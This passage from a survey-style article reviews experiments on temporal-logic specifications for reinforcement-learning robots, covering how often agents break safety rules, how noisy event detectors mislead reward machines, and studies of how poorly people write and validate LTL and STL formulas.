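Guo and colleagues also tested three of the methods on endless tasks. Response formulas require the robot to visit one zone after each visit to another, recurrence formulas require it to keep returning to certain zones, and persistence formulas require it to reach a zone and stay there. Each formula also forbids some zones throughout. For the coloured zones, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot broke a safety rule.

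| Type of formula | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, as in training | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Response: `always (blue implies eventually green)` | 44 | 32 | 5 |
| Recurrence: `always eventually blue and always eventually green` | 46 | 34 | 4 |
| Persistence: `eventually always yellow` | 23 | 17 | 4 |

GCRL-LTL violated `always not (yellow or magenta)` in almost half the runs with response and recurrence formulas, so a reader who took the rule at face value would be wrong about those runs. Violations may have increased partly because a robot that keeps moving has more chances to enter a forbidden zone. But violation rates on the same formula also differ between methods, by a factor of up to about ten. Guo and colleagues attribute GenZ-LTL's low rates to treating safety rules as strict limits during training, while the other two methods rely on a threshold that is hard to set.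 Their explanation should be read with some caution because GenZ-LTL is their own method.

An agent can also avoid violations without completing its task. Guo and colleagues put individually trained agents together in a shared environment and gave them cooperative tasks, such as reaching a zone at the same time. The GenZ-LTL agents succeeded in 69 per cent of these runs, broke a safety rule in 1 per cent and ran out of time in the other 30 per cent.

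No finite test can establish success on an endless task, so Guo and colleagues count how often the automaton for the formula reaches an accepting state in runs without a violation. On the robot arm under a persistence formula, GenZ-LTL never broke a safety rule but averaged only one visit to an accepting state per run. Under a recurrence formula, where each visit requires the arm to reach several regions, it averaged 12. The runs were therefore long enough for many more visits, and the arm seems to have touched its target region without staying there as the persistence formula requires.

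### When the detectors are wrong

*SpecRLBench* supplies correct labels at every step, so its results don't include errors in event detection. Real robots rely on cameras and other sensors to detect events. If a detector mistakes a storeroom for the office, reaching either room will count as satisfying `eventually office`, even though the formula itself is correct.

A single detection error can make a whole run count as a failure. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a reward machine has a rejecting state for failures the agent cannot recover from. Suppose such a machine enforces `always (not decoration)`, and its detector wrongly reports a broken decoration at one step in 1,000 on average. If these errors are independent, the machine will reach its rejecting state in 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs in which the robot breaks nothing.

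*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how agents can use reward machines when detection is unreliable. In its running example, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks similar, and has only an estimate of the chance that each square holds gold. For one square that actually holds pyrite, that estimate is 60 per cent.

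The simplest method treats anything above 50 per cent as gold. When the robot digs at that square, its copy of the machine moves to the state "has gold", and the robot sets off for the depot with worthless rock. The mistake persists because each machine state depends on the previous one. If the training rewards also came from these labels, the robot would learn to treat this trip as a complete success.

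A more careful method keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it after every step. Li and colleagues found that this can also produce large errors, because it treats repeated detections as independent evidence. After one dig at the pyrite square, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to having gold. After a second dig the calculation gives 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, and after five digs it gives 0.99. But the square either holds gold or doesn't, so digging there again adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.6. Li and colleagues warn that such errors can lead to unintended or dangerous behaviour.

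Their third method trains a model to estimate the current machine state directly from everything the agent has observed, so it can learn that repeated detections are linked. They show that only this one of the three methods can give correct probabilities when part of the environment's state is hidden, even if the other two have the best possible detectors.

Li and colleagues then trained agents in several environments with hidden information and complex observations. They report that using the structure of the reward machine increased both learning speed and total reward, despite the uncertain labels. The agents never had access to the correct labels, but they received the true rewards during training. Training a robot this way therefore still requires a reliable source of rewards, such as a simulator or a person who checks what the robot has dug up.

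## Experiments on reading and writing formulas

An agent with perfect detectors and perfect training still pursues the formula its designer wrote, so if the designer misunderstood the formula, the agent's behaviour will reflect the mistake. Greenman and colleagues began to study such mistakes after two of them heard a roboticist make an error while introducing LTL at a research colloquium. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed the error.

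### Four rounds of questions

The study, published in 2022, gave participants three tasks. They translated formulas into English, as someone reviewing a specification does. They wrote formulas for English sentences, as a designer does. They also judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas.

| Round | Participants | Preparation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 90 students in an applied logic course | two lectures and a lab session | two quizzes of up to 10 questions |
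| 2 (2021) | 57 students in the same course | four lectures, a lab session and two assignments | 19 |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | earlier exposure to LTL | 9 |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students in the same course | much as in round 2 | 19, answered while thinking aloud |

In the first round, students wrote most of the questions and answered one another's, because experts tend to overlook what beginners find hard. Software chose which questions to show, favouring those that produced disagreement. The 1,787 answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions, and the later rounds tested whether these persisted.

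The questions in rounds 2 and 3 were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, and those in round 4 were about a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. Greenman and colleagues added the trace questions after round 1 because someone who translates `red until green` as "red is on until green is on" has only copied the words. Round 4 was meant to separate misconceptions from slips caused by things like tiredness or misreading a question, so the students explained their reasoning aloud during a 25-minute video call.

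Two of the researchers classified the wrong answers with 11 labels, such as one for a missing "always". They revised the labels over eight rounds of practice and then measured their agreement on 28 formulas. Cohen's kappa was 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. One of them then labelled the remaining formulas, and the other spot-checked the results. Since the two had developed the labels together, the score doesn't show that an outsider would classify the answers the same way. Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that the two may have aligned their biases without removing them.

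### Writing was harder than reading

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in each direction.

| Task | Students, round 2 | Researchers, round 3 | Students, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| English to formula | 47 | 28 | 47 |

Judging traces was easier than either. The errors the team classified in that task made up about 12 per cent of answers in round 2, 3 per cent in round 3 and 14 per cent in round 4.

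The test itself may explain part of the gap between reading and writing. Most of the formulas people read were different from those they had to write, and the ones they had to write may have been harder. Marking also favoured reading, since a vague English translation can pass as correct but a written formula must be equivalent to the right one. The gap among the researchers is based on few answers, with about 13 of 87 translations and 16 of 58 formulas wrong. The gap among the round 2 students, who gave 285 answers in each direction, is too large to attribute to chance.

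Real specifications usually have several clauses. If a researcher gets each clause wrong 28 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a five-clause specification will be entirely right about 19 per cent of the time. This is only a rough indication, because one person's errors are probably not independent and designers can test and revise what they write.

### What people got wrong

Each row of the table gives a formula, a meaning people wrongly gave it, and a trace that fits one but not the other. As before, three dots stand for empty moments unless the table is marked otherwise.

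| Wrong belief | Formula | What the person thinks it means | Trace that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" goes without saying | `red implies eventually blue` | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | {} {red} {} … (formula true, meaning false) |
| "Until" doesn't require its second part | `red until blue` | Red stays on unless blue comes on | {red} {red} {red} …, with red on forever (formula false, meaning true) |
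| The first part must stop when the second begins | `red until blue` | Red stays on until blue comes on, and then goes off | {red} {red, blue} {} … (formula true, meaning false) |
| Nothing changes unless mentioned | `red and eventually always (not red)` | Red is on, then goes off once and stays off | {red} {} {red} {} … (formula true, meaning false) |

Leaving out "always" was the most common error in writing formulas. It appeared in 47 answers in round 2, 7 in round 3 and 10 in round 4, and at least once on every writing question. Without "always", a formula that starts with an implication applies only at the first moment. For example, `red implies eventually blue` is true if red is off at the first moment, whatever happens later. The correct version is `always (red implies eventually blue)`.

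Readers made the opposite mistake and assumed an "always" that was not there. The formula `red implies next next next red` means that if red is on now, it will be on three moments from now. Four researchers and four of the 11 students in round 4 misread it as a rule about every moment. This matters when a colleague reviews a specification, because a writer who leaves out "always" and a reader who assumes it will agree on the same wrong meaning.

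Half of the students in round 2, 9 of the 11 in round 4 and two of the researchers believed that "until" does not require its second part to happen. Logicians call the operator with that meaning "weak until". Confusing the two can give an agent a goal that nobody intended. Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep an emergency door closed unless an alarm sounds, and writes `(not door_open) until alarm`. The formula is false on every trace in which the alarm never sounds, so a robot that can reach the alarm button has a reason to press it.

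The everyday use of "until" in English can lead people to believe that the first condition must end when the second is met. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk about this research, gives two examples. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't imply that the robot leaves as soon as the battery is full, but "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" does suggest that the motor then stops. The formula `motor until destination` allows the motor to keep running after arrival. To require it to be off on arrival, the designer has to write `motor until (not motor and destination)`.

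The fourth belief comes from everyday experience, where a light stays on until someone switches it off. In LTL, a proposition can change at any moment unless the formula forbids it. The correct formula for the example is `red until always (not red)`, which also covers the case where red is never on. Greenman and colleagues found the assumption with both the lights and the locomotive, mostly in formulas with "eventually". In the coffee errand, someone who reads `coffee` as "has coffee" might write `eventually (coffee and office)`. No robot could satisfy this formula on the grid, because no square is both a coffee square and the office.

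A related error was common even among researchers. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", people wrote

`eventually (red and next always (not red))`

They assumed that "eventually" refers to the first moment when red is on. It can refer to any such moment, so the trace {red} {} {red} {} … satisfies the formula although red is on twice. A correct formula is `(not red) until (red and next always (not red))`. The researchers gave four wrong answers that relied on an unstated assumption of this kind, and all four had this form. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

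Other participants misplaced an operator, as in `(always red) until (not red)`. Under the paper's definition of "until", this formula is true of every trace in which red is off at the first moment, because the first part then does not have to hold. Greenman and colleagues make a small mistake in describing it as unsatisfiable.

English names for operators did not prevent errors and caused a new one. Students in round 2 used a version of LTL in which "next" is called `after`. Some wrote `Red after (not Red)`, as if `after` joined two clauses the way it does in English. Alloy, the modelling tool, accepted this and treated the space before `after` as "and". Its maintainers agreed to change this rule, and the course renamed the operator `next_state`.

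### How much the error rates can bear

All the participants had seen LTL before, and the students had just attended lectures on it. People with no training would probably do worse at writing formulas. The questions also used at most three propositions, while formulas in robotics papers often have more. The study may therefore underestimate how often people get specifications wrong.

Other features of the design may have made people seem worse at LTL than they are. The students in round 2 normally wrote LTL with software that can test what a formula means, but the survey instructions limited them to checking syntax. Greenman and colleagues think that full access might have reduced errors, and that some students may have used it anyway. They also point out that a checker compares a system with a formula, so it misses any mistake that both contain. The students received full credit for any honest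 attempt, so some may have taken less care than they would at work.

Some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable readings of ambiguous English. Asked to express "Blue will turn on", several people required blue to be off first, but the researchers meant only that blue would be on now or later. The researchers put 18 answers from round 2 in this category. If all 18 count as correct, the error rate for writing in that round falls from 47 to about 41 per cent. In round 4 no answers fell into this category and the error rate was again 47 per cent, so ambiguous wording does not explain most of the errors.

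Some correct answers concealed misunderstandings. For example, `(x until y) and eventually y` is equivalent to `x until y`, but the unnecessary last clause suggests its writer did not know that "until" already requires y to occur eventually. The researchers spot-checked correct answers and found several such cases, but did not count them.

The students also all came from one instructor's course at one university. Researchers from outside that course made many of the same mistakes, though less often, which suggests that the course did not cause the misconceptions. The researchers took part voluntarily and anonymously, so they may not be typical of people who publish on LTL.

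In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, lay people with no training in logic used an interface based on LTLf to interpret and formulate questions, and did significantly better than chance. But each question had four options, so chance was 25 per cent, and recognising the right option is easier than writing a formula from scratch. The result suggests that a good interface can make simple temporal questions accessible, but it gives little evidence about whether the same people could write an objective safely.

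### Earlier experiments with Z

Researchers had found similar problems with Z, a notation that describes a program's data and operations using set theory and logic. Vinter found that trained computer scientists fell back on the habits of ordinary language. This fits the LTL results, since everyday use of "until" would produce the misconceptions seen there.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, argue that how easily people can understand a specification is a key factor in how hard formal methods are to work with. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, their students' accuracy was 89 per cent on symbols, 79 per cent on a third task and 63 per cent on incomplete operations. Accuracy fell similarly in round 2 of the LTL study, from about 88 per cent on traces to 77 per cent in reading and 53 per cent in writing. The tasks in the two experiments are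 too different to compare individual figures. In both, though, students who knew what the symbols meant did not always use or understand a whole specification correctly.

### Errors about traces that end

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, repeated the exercise with LTLf. They surveyed 22 and 18 students from two classes of a course on self-programming agents, and 24 people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics. Many questions required two answers, one for finite traces and one for infinite traces. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

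| Group | Judging traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2023 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| Students, 2024 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium | 8 | 20 | 34 |

In every group, writing formulas was again the hardest of these tasks and judging traces the easiest. The rows are not directly comparable because the groups answered different sets of questions. The students had also just had a lecture on LTLf, while the symposium respondents had 15 minutes for the survey and only 11 of them said they knew LTLf specifically.

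Several errors concerned the last moment of a trace. In LTLf, `next blue` is false at that moment, so the one-moment trace {red} satisfies `red and not next blue`, even though the formula seems to mean that red is on at the first moment and blue is off at the second. Four answers overlooked the one-moment trace.

A more serious case is `always (red implies next (not red and next red))`. On an endless trace, this formula makes the red light blink on every second moment once it has come on. A finite trace can satisfy it only if red is never on, because every red moment requires another two steps later and the trace must end. Seven answers missed this, including one that said the trace needed at least three states. A designer who took this formula from a specification for endless runs and used it in finite training episodes would teach the agent never to switch the light on.

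The reverse confusion also occurred. One task was to write "green is on in the final state" in ordinary LTL, and six answers gave `eventually always green`. That formula is correct in LTLf, but ordinary LTL describes endless traces, which have no final state, so the right answer was that LTL can't express the sentence.

The assumption that "eventually" picks the first suitable moment also accounted for 24 wrong answers to the question about a light that is on exactly once. Eight of these answers came from the symposium. The 24 answers came from only 14 people, since most people who made the mistake in LTL also made it in LTLf.

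### Ready-made patterns

If the difficulty lies in choosing and placing operators, designers might do better with ready-made phrases. Property specification patterns are such phrases, each with a fixed translation into LTL. For example, "A precedes B" means B may happen only after A has happened, and "A leads to B" means B must follow whenever A happens.

In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) asked 215 computer science students in Vienna, 149 bachelor's and 66 master's, to write the kind of rules companies must comply with. The students used LTL, the patterns or a query language for event streams. Their rules were more correct overall with the patterns than with the other two, although the more advanced students seemed to do as well with the query language. In earlier experiments, Czepa and Zdun tested how well people understand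 existing specifications in the same three languages.

The paper also shows how easily specialists make mistakes in LTL. Czepa and colleagues give `(not activity2) until activity1` as a correct formula for the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. On a trace in which neither activity ever happens, the rule holds, but the formula is false because activity 1 never occurs. The rule needs "weak until". Half of the students in round 2 of the LTL study had the same misconception. If the graders in Vienna also read "until" this way, they will have accepted some wrong LTL answers, and the advantage of the patterns would be larger than reported.

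A pattern avoids this mistake because someone has already chosen the right operator, but it helps only with objectives that fit one of the available phrases.

### Whether teaching removes the errors

Greenman and colleagues cite education research that gives little reason to expect lectures alone to correct misconceptions. Their own figures are consistent with this, since students who had attended four lectures and completed two assignments still wrote almost half of their formulas incorrectly.

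As part of the 2024 study, 31 students in an embedded systems course answered questions on LTL after only reading the textbook, and 24 answered a second set after a lecture. The error rate for writing formulas was 66 per cent before the lecture and 63 per cent after it. For translating formulas into English, it fell from 48 to 39 per cent. The second set of questions was harder, so the figures may hide some learning.

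One question that appeared in both sets asked for a formula meaning that the red light cannot stay on for three states in a row. Before the lecture, 8 of the 31 students wrote `always not next next next red`, apparently thinking that three uses of "next" cover three states, when they refer only to the third state ahead. After the lecture, 3 of the 24 did. Greenman and colleagues had suspected this misconception in round 1 of the earlier study but dropped it because almost nobody in the later rounds had it. It may therefore be a misconception that teaching corrects, although the numbers are small and seven students did not take the second survey.

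The best result comes from the 2023 class on self-programming agents, whose students answered 92 per cent of the questions from the 2022 study correctly after one lecture, compared with roughly three-quarters in round 2. They had chosen an advanced course in which temporal logic is central, so the difference may be due as much to the kind of student who takes the course as to the teaching. The result still shows that high accuracy on short formulas is possible.

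*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free online program that tries to correct misconceptions through practice. It generates a formula and alters it in ways that match known errors to create the wrong options for a multiple-choice question. For example, it removes "always" from `always (engine implies eventually headlight)` to make one wrong option and "eventually" to make another. A user who picks a wrong option sees a trace on which it differs from the correct formula. After at least five wrong answers, the program explains the user's most likely misconception and why it is wrong, and it chooses later questions that test the same weakness.

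By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23 per cent of them incorrectly. The missing "always" was again the most common error, accounting for 29 per cent of the wrong answers. This result depends partly on which wrong options the program offers, and a program that offers only known errors can't reveal new ones. Users answered an average of about nine questions. At an error rate of 23 per cent, it takes about 21 questions to make five mistakes, so many users probably never reached the explanations of their misconceptions.

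Prasad and colleagues do not report in that paper whether users improved. In their 2026 talk, they address the question with a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions the student has already answered. Such a model can show whether answers improve with practice, but not whether the tutor caused the improvement, because many users are taking a course on LTL at the same time. To find out, researchers would have to give some students the tutor and others ordinary exercises, then test both groups again some weeks later on formulas they write themselves.

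*Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (2026) describes software that searches student exercises for recurring errors. In modal logic, whose operators for "necessarily" and "possibly" resemble temporal logic's "always" and "eventually", the software found rewriting rules that accounted for 79 per cent of 12,482 pairs of formulas. A teacher could prepare for mistakes this regular. A computer science educator judged 18 groups of the modal-logic errors suitable as a basis for feedback, though at least seven needed finer distinctions.

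*Tempus fugit* (2026) is a game in which wizards' spells are formulas in a temporal logic about the past, with operators such as "previously" and "once". A table at the top of the screen shows the trace of the rounds so far. The game gives no translations of the formulas because working them out is part of the challenge. A player who misreads some formulas can still win by understanding enough of the others, but a single misread clause can give a robot the wrong objective.

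## Experiments on checking whether a specification is right

Someone can understand every operator in a formula and still approve it when it allows a bad outcome. Validating a specification is harder than judging one trace because the reader has to rule out a bad outcome in every trace the specification allows, including ones no sensible person would plan.

Suppose a robot on a grid has 30 steps to reach a goal, and it loses if it comes within one square of a stationary opponent. In signal temporal logic (STL), with the operators in words, a designer might write

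`(eventually from 0 to 30: at_goal) and (always from 0 to 10: not near_opponent)`

The obvious route goes around the opponent and reaches the goal at step 8, so it satisfies the formula and wins. But the robot could also wait for ten steps, pass beside the opponent at step 15 and reach the goal at step 20, which satisfies the formula but loses. A reader could check a hundred variations on the obvious route without noticing that the formula lacks a condition to rule out this losing run.

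Hurley and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than errors in carrying them out. If so, checking whether a specification is right matters more than any other kind of checking. Two experiments have measured how well people do it.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults in 2023. They recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and also wrote to formal-methods research groups with which they had no ties. The task was based on a version of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and the participant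 chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and blue still loses.

Participants saw specifications in three formats. One was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The third was a decision tree, which some programs for learning STL formulas produce. Before the test, participants read the rules of the game and an explanation of the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback.

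On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Allowing for the size of the sample, the true average for people like these could be between about 40 and 50 per cent. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so the typical participant did no better than someone who answered "valid" every time, who would score about 50 per cent.

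Some participants must have been much better at the task than others. If all 62 had the average 45 per cent chance of being right on every case, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, less than half of what Siu and colleagues observed. Familiarity with formal methods predicted success only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in participants' ranks. Education also predicted accuracy in the main analysis, but not in a simpler follow-up test.

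Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification made a detectable difference, though longer and more deeply nested specifications had slightly more errors. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about long ones.

Participants still preferred the English text, and several said that it helped to have the symbols explained. Preference is a poor guide to performance here, yet some researchers measure little else. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how far machine-written program specifications helped them understand the programs, but these ratings don't establish whether they understood them. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025), machine-written explanations of logic programs received higher quality ratings than hand-written templates, but people who learned from the machine-written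 explanations did no better than people who taught themselves.

Siu told MIT News that formal specifications may be interpretable "in some restricted and abstract sense", but not in a way that helps with practical validation.

### The tendency to approve

Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.82 and −1.12, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

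Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants stopped once they had found one winning plan. In the example of the robot and the opponent, a reader who did this would find the eight-step route and approve the formula. The bias is worrying because reviewers are most likely to misjudge the specifications they should reject.

The three-answer format may account for part of the pattern. A reader who approves 60 per cent of valid specifications and rejects 60 per cent of invalid ones has no bias towards approval. But if that reader can only guess which of the two reasons for rejection applies, they would score 60 per cent on valid specifications and 30 per cent on invalid ones, because a rejection for the wrong reason counts as an error.

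Evidence from tasks with only two answers is mixed. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace questions from the 2022 study of LTL by Greenman and colleagues, separating the traces that satisfied the formula from those that did not. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every group except the non-matching traces in what appears to be the last round. Students in round 2 also had more trouble with non-matching traces than with matching ones. This fits a bias towards saying yes, but the last round had only 11 students, and a real difference could easily go undetected in a group that small. Accuracy on traces was high overall, so any bias was mild. Vinter had found a similar bias among people who checked specifications in Z.

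However, a later experiment with a similar game and two possible answers found that whether the specification was valid had no significant effect. The tendency to approve may therefore be real but depend on how the question is asked.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The 13 who described themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. The confidence of a team's most experienced member is therefore weak evidence that a specification they have checked is correct.

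### Building examples before answering

Hurley and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. They had reason to expect this, since a review of 225 studies had found that science and engineering students learn more from doing exercises than from only listening.

The 55 participants played a simpler game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, answering "valid" if an agent that satisfied the specification would always win and "invalid" if it could lose. A control group simply answered. Participants in the other two groups first had to draw paths on the grid. They needed three paths that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, software checked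 each path against the specification and rejected any that broke it.

The table leaves out four people who thought aloud as they worked and eight whom Hurley and colleagues judged to have given up.

| Group | Participants counted | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 13 | 62 | 13 | 20 |
| Drawing paths | 15 | 66 | 16 | 36 |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 15 | 67 | 16 | 40 |

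Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent and did not clearly improve their accuracy. But the groups were small, and by a rough calculation the results are compatible with anything from a 5-point loss to a 14-point gain from the exercise, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

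Neither education, technical background nor familiarity with formal methods significantly predicted accuracy. This is weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because the test had only ten questions. If every participant had the same 65 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 15 points, which is the spread that Hurley and colleagues found. The test could therefore barely distinguish good validators from poor ones, so it could not show what makes someone good at validation.

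Without feedback, 34 per cent of participants' paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step and others ignored whole clauses. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths, about 21 per cent. Many participants therefore had trouble satisfying the formula once, which is easier than reasoning about every run.

Participants who drew paths that obeyed a specification could still misjudge whether it was valid. When the specification was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than those who answered correctly. The rules of the exercise help explain this. Participants who called a specification valid had to draw three winning paths that it allowed, which can be easy even when the specification is invalid, because it can still allow many winning paths. Those who called it invalid had to draw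 a losing path that it allowed, and some drew a path that it forbade, so they gave the right answer for a wrong reason.

The pattern was necessarily reversed for valid specifications. A valid specification allows only winning paths, so nobody can draw an allowed path that loses.

Drawing winning paths may draw attention away from the dangerous ones, as Hurley and colleagues suggest. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would let it. The participant checked whether the robot would reach the goal in time only after finding that it could not get caught. Six participants described considering both the danger and the deadline.

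Confidence again did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in any group. People with more experience in science and technology were more confident, and the link between experience and confidence was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Why 45 and 65 per cent are not comparable

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that people improved from 45 to 65 per cent, or that the 2024 game was easier.

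| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | three | two |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per participant | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Task | fetch a flag and return | reach a goal in 30 steps |
| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The number of answer choices alone could explain most of the gap. If half of the cases were valid, a reader who judges 60 per cent of specifications correctly but guesses at the reasons would score 45 per cent with three choices and 60 per cent with two. Hurley and colleagues also excluded people who gave up, which probably raised their average score.

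### How much the objections weaken the results

Most participants had never seen temporal logic, and some said that the unfamiliar symbols held them back. But the English version in the 2023 experiment did not produce better scores, which suggests that symbols were not the main obstacle. The 2024 specifications used words for the logical and temporal operators, such as "always" and "eventually", with phrases such as "from time 3 to time 10", and kept symbols only for comparisons such as `x < 4`. Accuracy was still well short of what a safety review would need. Readers of English wording still have to think about every run, and they bring habits from ordinary language that may not fit the logic.

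Participants in both experiments also learned the game, the notation and the task in a single session, and a course of several weeks might have helped. Vinter's work on Z offers some evidence for this. Years of experience with formal methods predicted correct interpretation better than any other factor, while short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. An organisation that relies on people to check specifications would need a few who have done it for years, and neither experiment measured how well such people perform.

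Only 13 participants in 2023 and 7 in 2024 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, too few to settle whether such expertise helps people check specifications. Specialists in formal methods also mostly write specifications or build tools that use them, and seldom check them by hand. Siu and colleagues suspect that practice in finding ways to break rules, as auditors have, might help more than practice in writing them. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers and forensic accountants, which nobody seems to have done yet.

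Participants in 2023 earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with another $25 for the highest score. In 2024 they earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer. Participants who approved a bad specification lost only the payment for that answer, whereas an engineer might lose a job over it. Some participants made little effort: eight of the 51 in the three groups gave up by the researchers' criteria. Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, but that may not be enough, since doubling the time spent on the task had no clear effect.

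Real reviewers also have some idea of how often specifications are wrong. Suppose 90 out of 100 specifications are valid, and the imaginary reader from the previous section checks them all. The reader approves 54 valid specifications and 4 invalid ones, so an approved specification is valid 93 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent before the check. The reader also rejects 36 valid specifications and 6 invalid ones. Six out of seven rejections are therefore mistaken, and colleagues who discovered this would soon ignore the reader's objections.

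Validating a real specification may well be harder than validating one for this artificial game, because winning is a much clearer aim than "drive considerately near cyclists" and the opponents stood still. It could be easier in other ways, because a real designer would know the building and the robot, could run simulations, and could discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. A model checker could have answered every question in these games, because the rules for winning can themselves be written as a specification. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they used winning as a stand-in for wishes that nobody has managed to write down because they needed to know the right answers to score the participants. The experiments therefore measure what people can do by reading and reasoning, without software that explores the runs for them.

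The most serious doubt concerns the vocabulary. Hurley and colleagues wrote all their conditions as positions on the grid, and did so deliberately to keep the task from being trivial. If the opponent stands on square (5, 5), "not near the opponent" becomes

`x < 4 or x > 6 or y < 4 or y > 6`

A reader has to work out that this describes a three-by-three block and then notice that the opponent is in the middle of it. A good designer would define a proposition called `near_opponent` and let the labelling function do the arithmetic. Hurley and colleagues say that a formula about distances from the goal and the opponents would have made the task too easy. Their result therefore applies to formulas written in raw measurements, as many learned STL formulas are, and is less informative about formulas whose propositions have meaningful names, like those for the coffee errand. But named propositions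 would not have exposed the flaw in the robot and opponent example, where the duty to keep away from the opponent ends at step 10. A reader would also have to trust that the labelling function computes the propositions correctly.

These objections leave open the possibility that formal specifications could be readable for trained readers with good tools and well-chosen names. They don't justify the claim that specifications are inherently readable, because the people who make that claim seldom limit it to those conditions.

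### The missing comparison

Neither experiment shows that temporal logic is worse than the alternatives, because neither had a group answer the same questions after reading a numerical reward function, a reward machine or a program. Without those comparisons, a score of 45 or 65 per cent could be better or worse than people would get with another language.

Reward functions could easily be harder to check. Suppose a robot receives 10 points for delivering coffee and loses 1 point for each step and 5 for each decoration it breaks, with no discounting. It will break a decoration whenever doing so saves more than five steps. To tell whether it will break any, a reader has to compare the best route on the map with the best route that breaks nothing. The formula `always (not decoration)` rules out breakages, and a reader can see this without calculating routes. Code might have a different advantage,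 because far more people have practice reading it.

Other experiments compare languages, but not the ones that would answer this question. Czepa and colleagues compared LTL, ready-made patterns and a language for event streams. In *On the Understandability of Semantic Constraints for Behavioral Software Architecture Compliance*, 190 participants worked with ordinary English, a language based on patterns, or a language of causes and effects. They worked on rules for how software components should behave, not objectives for a learning agent. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret LTL formulas with and without machine-written explanations, so all of them read LTL.

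A suitable experiment would need only one game and one aim. Researchers would write the same objectives, with the same mistakes, as formulas, reward machines, reward functions and short programs, and give each form to a different group. The names used in all four would need to be equally helpful, because otherwise they could cause differences between the groups. No other team appears to have repeated either of the existing experiments, so even the basic error rates come from one laboratory.

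### Checking by example

Siu and colleagues recommended two changes that might make validation easier: showing people examples of what a specification allows, and asking them to choose among several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one. Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested PICK, a program that does both, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026).

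PICK starts with an English description and several candidate formulas from a language model or some other source. The program looks for traces on which the candidates disagree, and the user says whether each trace is acceptable. Each answer counts for or against every candidate, and a candidate is dropped after two votes against it. The process ends when one candidate has enough support or none is left.

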